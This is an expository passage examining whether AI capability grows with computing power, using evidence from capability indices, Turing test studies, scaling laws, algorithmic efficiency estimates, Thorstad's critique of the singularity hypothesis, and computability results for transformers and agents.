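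In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on a scale like Epoch's. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single scale can't represent this pattern, because it requires one of the two tests to be harder for everyone. The Lab therefore rated each test-taker on four abilities instead of one, and compared AI models with nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts.

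At the end of August 2026, just before Astra's release, the best models outperformed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On long practical tasks, they roughly matched skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they were probably better than average people but worse than experts. No leading model had taken the older question-and-answer tests used for the fourth ability.

Even the science result is less impressive than it sounds. On one set of four-choice science questions, the best model scored 94.6%, experts 81.2%, and skilled generalists 22%, which is slightly worse than guessing. The Lab thinks that scores on such tests depend more on knowing facts from a whole field than on the ability to do research.

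The Lab had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-takers and tests, so it had to add assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as generalists at every ability. That is plausible for chemistry, but for abstract puzzles it imposes a ranking of people that the data might not show. The ten runs of the calculation also produced two different answers, which fitted the scores equally well. In six runs the best models had passed average people on abstract puzzles, and in the other four they had not.

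### The Turing test

Kurzweil's criterion for 2029, passing a Turing test, avoids this problem by leaving the comparison to human judges. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decide which was the person. When they instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it as the human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, was chosen 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Jones and Bergen call the results the first empirical evidence that a machine has passed a standard three-party Turing test.

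The percentages don't rank the systems by ability. GPT-4.5's score of 73% means only that its messages were closer than those of real people to what the judges expected of a person. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, scored 23%. GPT-4o, tested without the persona instructions, scored 21%, although it can do far more than ELIZA.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's original instructions more closely and got the opposite result. Only one of their participants mistook the language model for the human, and they say it is premature to claim that such models have passed the test. They tested a version of GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the different result could be due to the model as well as the rules.

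Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor has stricter rules than Jones and Bergen's test. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Each judge has 24 times as long as in Jones and Bergen's test to find a weakness, such as forgetting what was said at the start.

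Neither experiment followed those rules, so Kurzweil's forecast remains open. When machines reach human level also depends on the test. GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute version of the Turing test early in 2025. Later that year GPT-5, a more capable model by Epoch's index, scored only 57% on a scale where 100% represents a well-educated adult, and it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

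## Does more computing power produce a higher measured level?

Kurzweil's argument holds only if the measured level of machines rises with their computing power. Researchers can test this for computing rate by training similar AI models with different amounts of computing and comparing their scores. They usually measure the amount as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A computer that is ten times as fast performs ten times as many operations in the same time. For computability class, the evidence consists of proofs about transformers, the neural networks behind language models.

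### What a tenfold increase buys

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and is the logarithm of its perplexity. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a scaling law: loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, if developers choose the best model size for each amount of compute. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, because 2^20 is about a million.

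Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for loss that includes a minimum above zero, and in which a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that minimum.

Lower loss doesn't automatically mean greater general capability. Ho and colleagues connected compute with their capability scores, which combine results from many benchmarks. For models that share the same training method and data, they used the equation

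capability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, ln is the natural logarithm and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units more than GPT-4, so a tenfold increase covers a little over a third of that gap. Covering all of it with compute alone would take an increase of about 500 times. This figure is very uncertain, because k was 0.12 for one family and 0.20 for another, which would make it about 6,300 or 190.

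The same equation can be used to estimate roughly how much Kurzweil's cheaper hardware would raise the measured level without better algorithms. If compute per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the same training budget will buy about 20,000 times as much compute in 2045 as in 2026. That would add about 1.7 units, or 1.6 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it suggests that cheaper hardware alone would bring a modest rise on this scale.

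### Better algorithms

Training compute has grown much faster than computing power per dollar, because developers have also spent more money. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Developers also find methods that reach the same score with less compute. In a 2024 paper, Ho and other colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, which makes training about 3 times as efficient each year. The later estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on capability scores, is a gain of about 6-fold per year, with a range from 1 to 50. Their central estimate rose to 9-fold when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest scores.

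Aaron Scher has estimated that the compute needed to match a level already reached by a leading model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This fall is known as catch-up progress. Catching up can be easier than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, a method called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

These differences compound every year. After three years, a level that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 1/27 as many if efficiency tripled each year, 1/216 as many if it grew sixfold each year, and 1/216,000 as many if it grew 60-fold each year. A forecaster who knew exactly how much hardware would be available could still be wrong by orders of magnitude about what developers could do with it.

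Ho and colleagues' figures also give a rough estimate of how much compute contributed. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms contributed about 0.30 units of that. The remaining 0.25 units would require a 4.5-fold increase in compute each year, which matches the growth that Sevilla and Roldán found. Compute would then account for slightly less than half of the rise, although this estimate is as uncertain as k.

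### A higher score from less training

Earlier GPT models used roughly a hundred times as much compute as their predecessors. According to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the same increase would have brought GPT-5's pretraining to 10²⁷ operations. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. The exact compute figures are uncertain.

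GPT-5 nevertheless scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. By their equation, a gain that large from compute alone would require about 28 times as much compute. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the stages after pretraining, and applied them to a smaller model. Compute therefore doesn't determine a model's level, even among models that one company releases in the same year.

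The comparison doesn't show that extra pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated the effect of compute from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, which left little time for training methods to change. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its benchmark results were on or above the trend estimated from those models. Ho and colleagues' scores also fit, with GPT-4.5 0.49 units above GPT-4 when a tenfold increase should add 0.39. But better algorithms should have added more than half a unit in the almost two years between the two models. GPT-4.5 probably missed much of this gain because it wasn't a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers.

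A more extreme example is R1-0528, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the forum discussion *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 100 to 200 times fewer than for GPT-4.5. By the companies' own figures, R1-0528 got 81% on a set of graduate-level science questions and GPT-4.5 got 71%.

### Computing while answering

Reasoning models also use more computing after training. Every token they write takes another pass through the network, so a long argument can take hundreds of times as much computing as a short answer.

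In 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, solved an average of 74% of the problems on a difficult school mathematics exam when it answered each one once. When OpenAI had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, it solved 83%. Later that year, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 on its first set of abstract puzzles. The model scored 75.7% in one set-up and 87.5% in another that used about 172 times as much computing. In both cases, using many times more computing raised the score by about ten percentage points, though in the second case this also cut the errors by about half.

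A trained model therefore has a range of measured levels, depending on how much computing power its user uses for each answer. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores often depend on this amount, and they list the setting for some models, such as how many tokens Claude Opus 4 could use for thinking. Kurzweil's falling prices also help, because the same money buys longer reasoning. But GPT-4o solved only 12% of the same exam, and o1 did much better with a single answer, so training a model to use written steps well mattered more than giving it more attempts.

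### Exponential computing, linear gains?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad sees the modest return on computing power as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially over time, but performance had improved only about linearly.

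Thorstad also points out that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He asks anyone who accepts such a figure to define the intelligence that grew so much and to explain why more of it would have the expected effects. This is a serious challenge to Kurzweil because his multiples of human intelligence are ratios of computing rates.

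One reply is that a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one in the stronger player's favour. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points to a program's rating, it also multiplies the program's odds against the original version by about 3.2. After three such increases, the program is 600 points stronger and its odds are about 32 to 1.

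Thorstad anticipated this kind of reply and invited his opponents to find a plausible measure that rises exponentially, which he wrote that nobody had yet done. METR's time horizon is a good candidate because it rises exponentially with Ho and colleagues' capability score. Combining that relation with their estimate of k gives the following results for increasing training compute while keeping algorithms the same.

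| Increase in training compute | Rise in capability score | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.39 | 4.2 times |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 17 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.16 | 72 times |

These figures are rough because they combine two uncertain estimates from different sets of models. They support Thorstad on the capability score, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, so exponential growth in compute produces linear growth in the score. The time horizon also grows more slowly than compute, but it still grows exponentially when compute does.

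Thorstad writes that if intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. That is true if intelligence grows as the logarithm of computing power, but not if it grows as a power of it, such as the square root. In that case, quadrupling computing power every year would double intelligence every year.

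Both scales describe the same models, so the data can't show which scale is right. The time horizon has a natural unit and is closer to what an employer might care about. But doubling the horizon doesn't mean doubling intelligence, so Thorstad's request for a definition is still unanswered.

A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post summarising Thorstad's paper, avoids the problem by counting research work instead of measuring intelligence. If investment makes the equivalent of a year of a researcher's work cheap enough, machines could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people. This reply is good for practical purposes and preserves much of Kurzweil's forecast, since cheaper computing can run more copies of the same machine. However, none of those copies has to be at a higher level of intelligence.

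All these calculations assume that present trends continue. As a warning, Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model, fitted to past population growth, which implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer represents each token of a text as a list of numbers and processes these lists in a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list with information from other lists, giving more weight to those that seem relevant.

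*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) therefore compares a single pass with fixed-depth circuits of logic gates. These circuits may have more gates for longer inputs, but a signal never passes through more than a fixed number of them. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. Deciding whether most voters in an election of any size said yes isn't in AC⁰, but it is in TC⁰, which also allows gates that take a majority vote.

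A single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰ if the transformer stores each number with a fixed number of bits, and only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. These limits apply to texts of unlimited length, so a transformer may still solve every short case of a problem outside its class.

Suppose a conjurer hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups two at a time. A transformer answering in one pass must work out the ball's final position from the whole list of swaps. Most computer scientists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length. The problem becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, because each step then requires only the previous position and the next swap.

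### More power from written steps

According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), written steps take transformers beyond TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that includes the cup problem. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ or even, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, that it is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

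The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it writes. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the steps, they can simulate any Turing machine by using the written text as a record of the tape.

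The result about P assumes a simplified form of attention, which gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest. Real language models use softmax attention, which gives every position at least a little weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that softmax transformers with written steps can also simulate any Turing machine. For arbitrary inputs, the proof requires the network to receive information about the relative positions of tokens. It also requires a number of written steps that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the simulated computation, so it does not show that such simulation is practical.

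### Fixed models and their memory

These proofs usually allow some part of the transformer to grow with the problem. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that a real model has a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision. A proof that uses a larger window for each longer input applies to an infinite family of models rather than to any single model.

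Cui and colleagues therefore studied a fixed model together with the software that decides what goes into its window. If the software repeatedly replaces old text with a short summary, the whole system can do no more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory. It can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, because a summary of limited size can't preserve every detail of a long string. The system is more powerful if the software keeps the text in a queue, moving the window forward and adding each new token at the end. The text then serves as memory proportional to the length of the input.

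| Set-up | Main assumption | What it can compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | Fixed precision | Problems in AC⁰ at most | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| One pass | Precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Problems in TC⁰ at most | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Polynomially many written steps | Growing precision, simplified attention | Exactly the problems in P | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
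| Old text replaced by summaries | Fixed window and precision | At most what a machine with fixed memory can | Cui and colleagues |
| Text kept in a queue | Fixed window and precision | What a Turing machine with memory proportional to the input can | Cui and colleagues |
| External memory the model can read and write | Fixed window and precision | What any Turing machine can | Cui and colleagues |

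In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove that transformers with summaries can simulate Turing machines. This is consistent with the result about summaries discussed above because they let the model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the memory that the simulated machine needs. For any fixed model, the simulation works only up to some amount of memory. Their assumptions are otherwise realistic, with softmax attention and numbers rounded about as coarsely as in real models.

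The newest of these results concerns agents, which are systems that call a language model repeatedly and let it use tools. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. As a text gets longer, attention dilutes the effect of each token, so changing one digit changes the network's output less and less. The network eventually can't separate different answers by any fixed margin of confidence.

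An agent avoids this difficulty by working through the computation one step at a time. In Qiao and colleagues' design, one transformer chooses the next step, another carries it out, and simple tools write the result to a memory of unlimited size. For any Turing machine, they can construct an agent of this kind that carries out the same computation.

### Do these classes match measured levels?

A model's class depends more on the software and tools around it than on its ability. Cui and colleagues show that for any Turing machine with memory proportional to its input, there is a transformer with a window of only two tokens that can do the same computation, if software keeps the transformer's text in a queue. A leading model that relies only on summaries of its earlier text is in a lower class, though it would do far better on any benchmark. Coding tools such as Claude Code also summarise old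 text, but they can run programs, which is enough to let them carry out any computation, whichever model they use.

Models with the same basic abilities can also have very different scores. GPT-4o and o1 can both write intermediate steps, so these theorems give no reason to put them in different computability classes. But on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. OpenAI trained o1 to make better use of its steps, and a computability class doesn't measure how well a system uses its abilities.

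A change of class can still come with better performance. Qiao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Each model either answered in a single response, where it could write out its reasoning, or worked as an agent that did one operation at a time and stored each result. With 30 operations, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher. With only a few operations, the agents sometimes did no better or did worse, because a mistake in any of their separate decisions could make the answer wrong.

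Working as an agent raised the overall accuracy of GLM-4.5-Air, one of the three models, from 73% to 83%. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as badly formatted answers rose from 11 to 90. The theorem doesn't explain this improvement by itself, since a machine with fixed memory can in principle handle every expression of limited length. Dividing the work into small steps made the model more reliable on problems already within its class.

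Brösamle and Eckstein found a similar gap between theory and training when they taught small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search. Models that regularly summarised their progress solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their written steps failed once the text became too long. Larger models handled longer texts better, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although some earlier theorems suggest that precision is the limiting factor. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that a transformer may be unable to learn a task even if some choice of its connection strengths would solve it.
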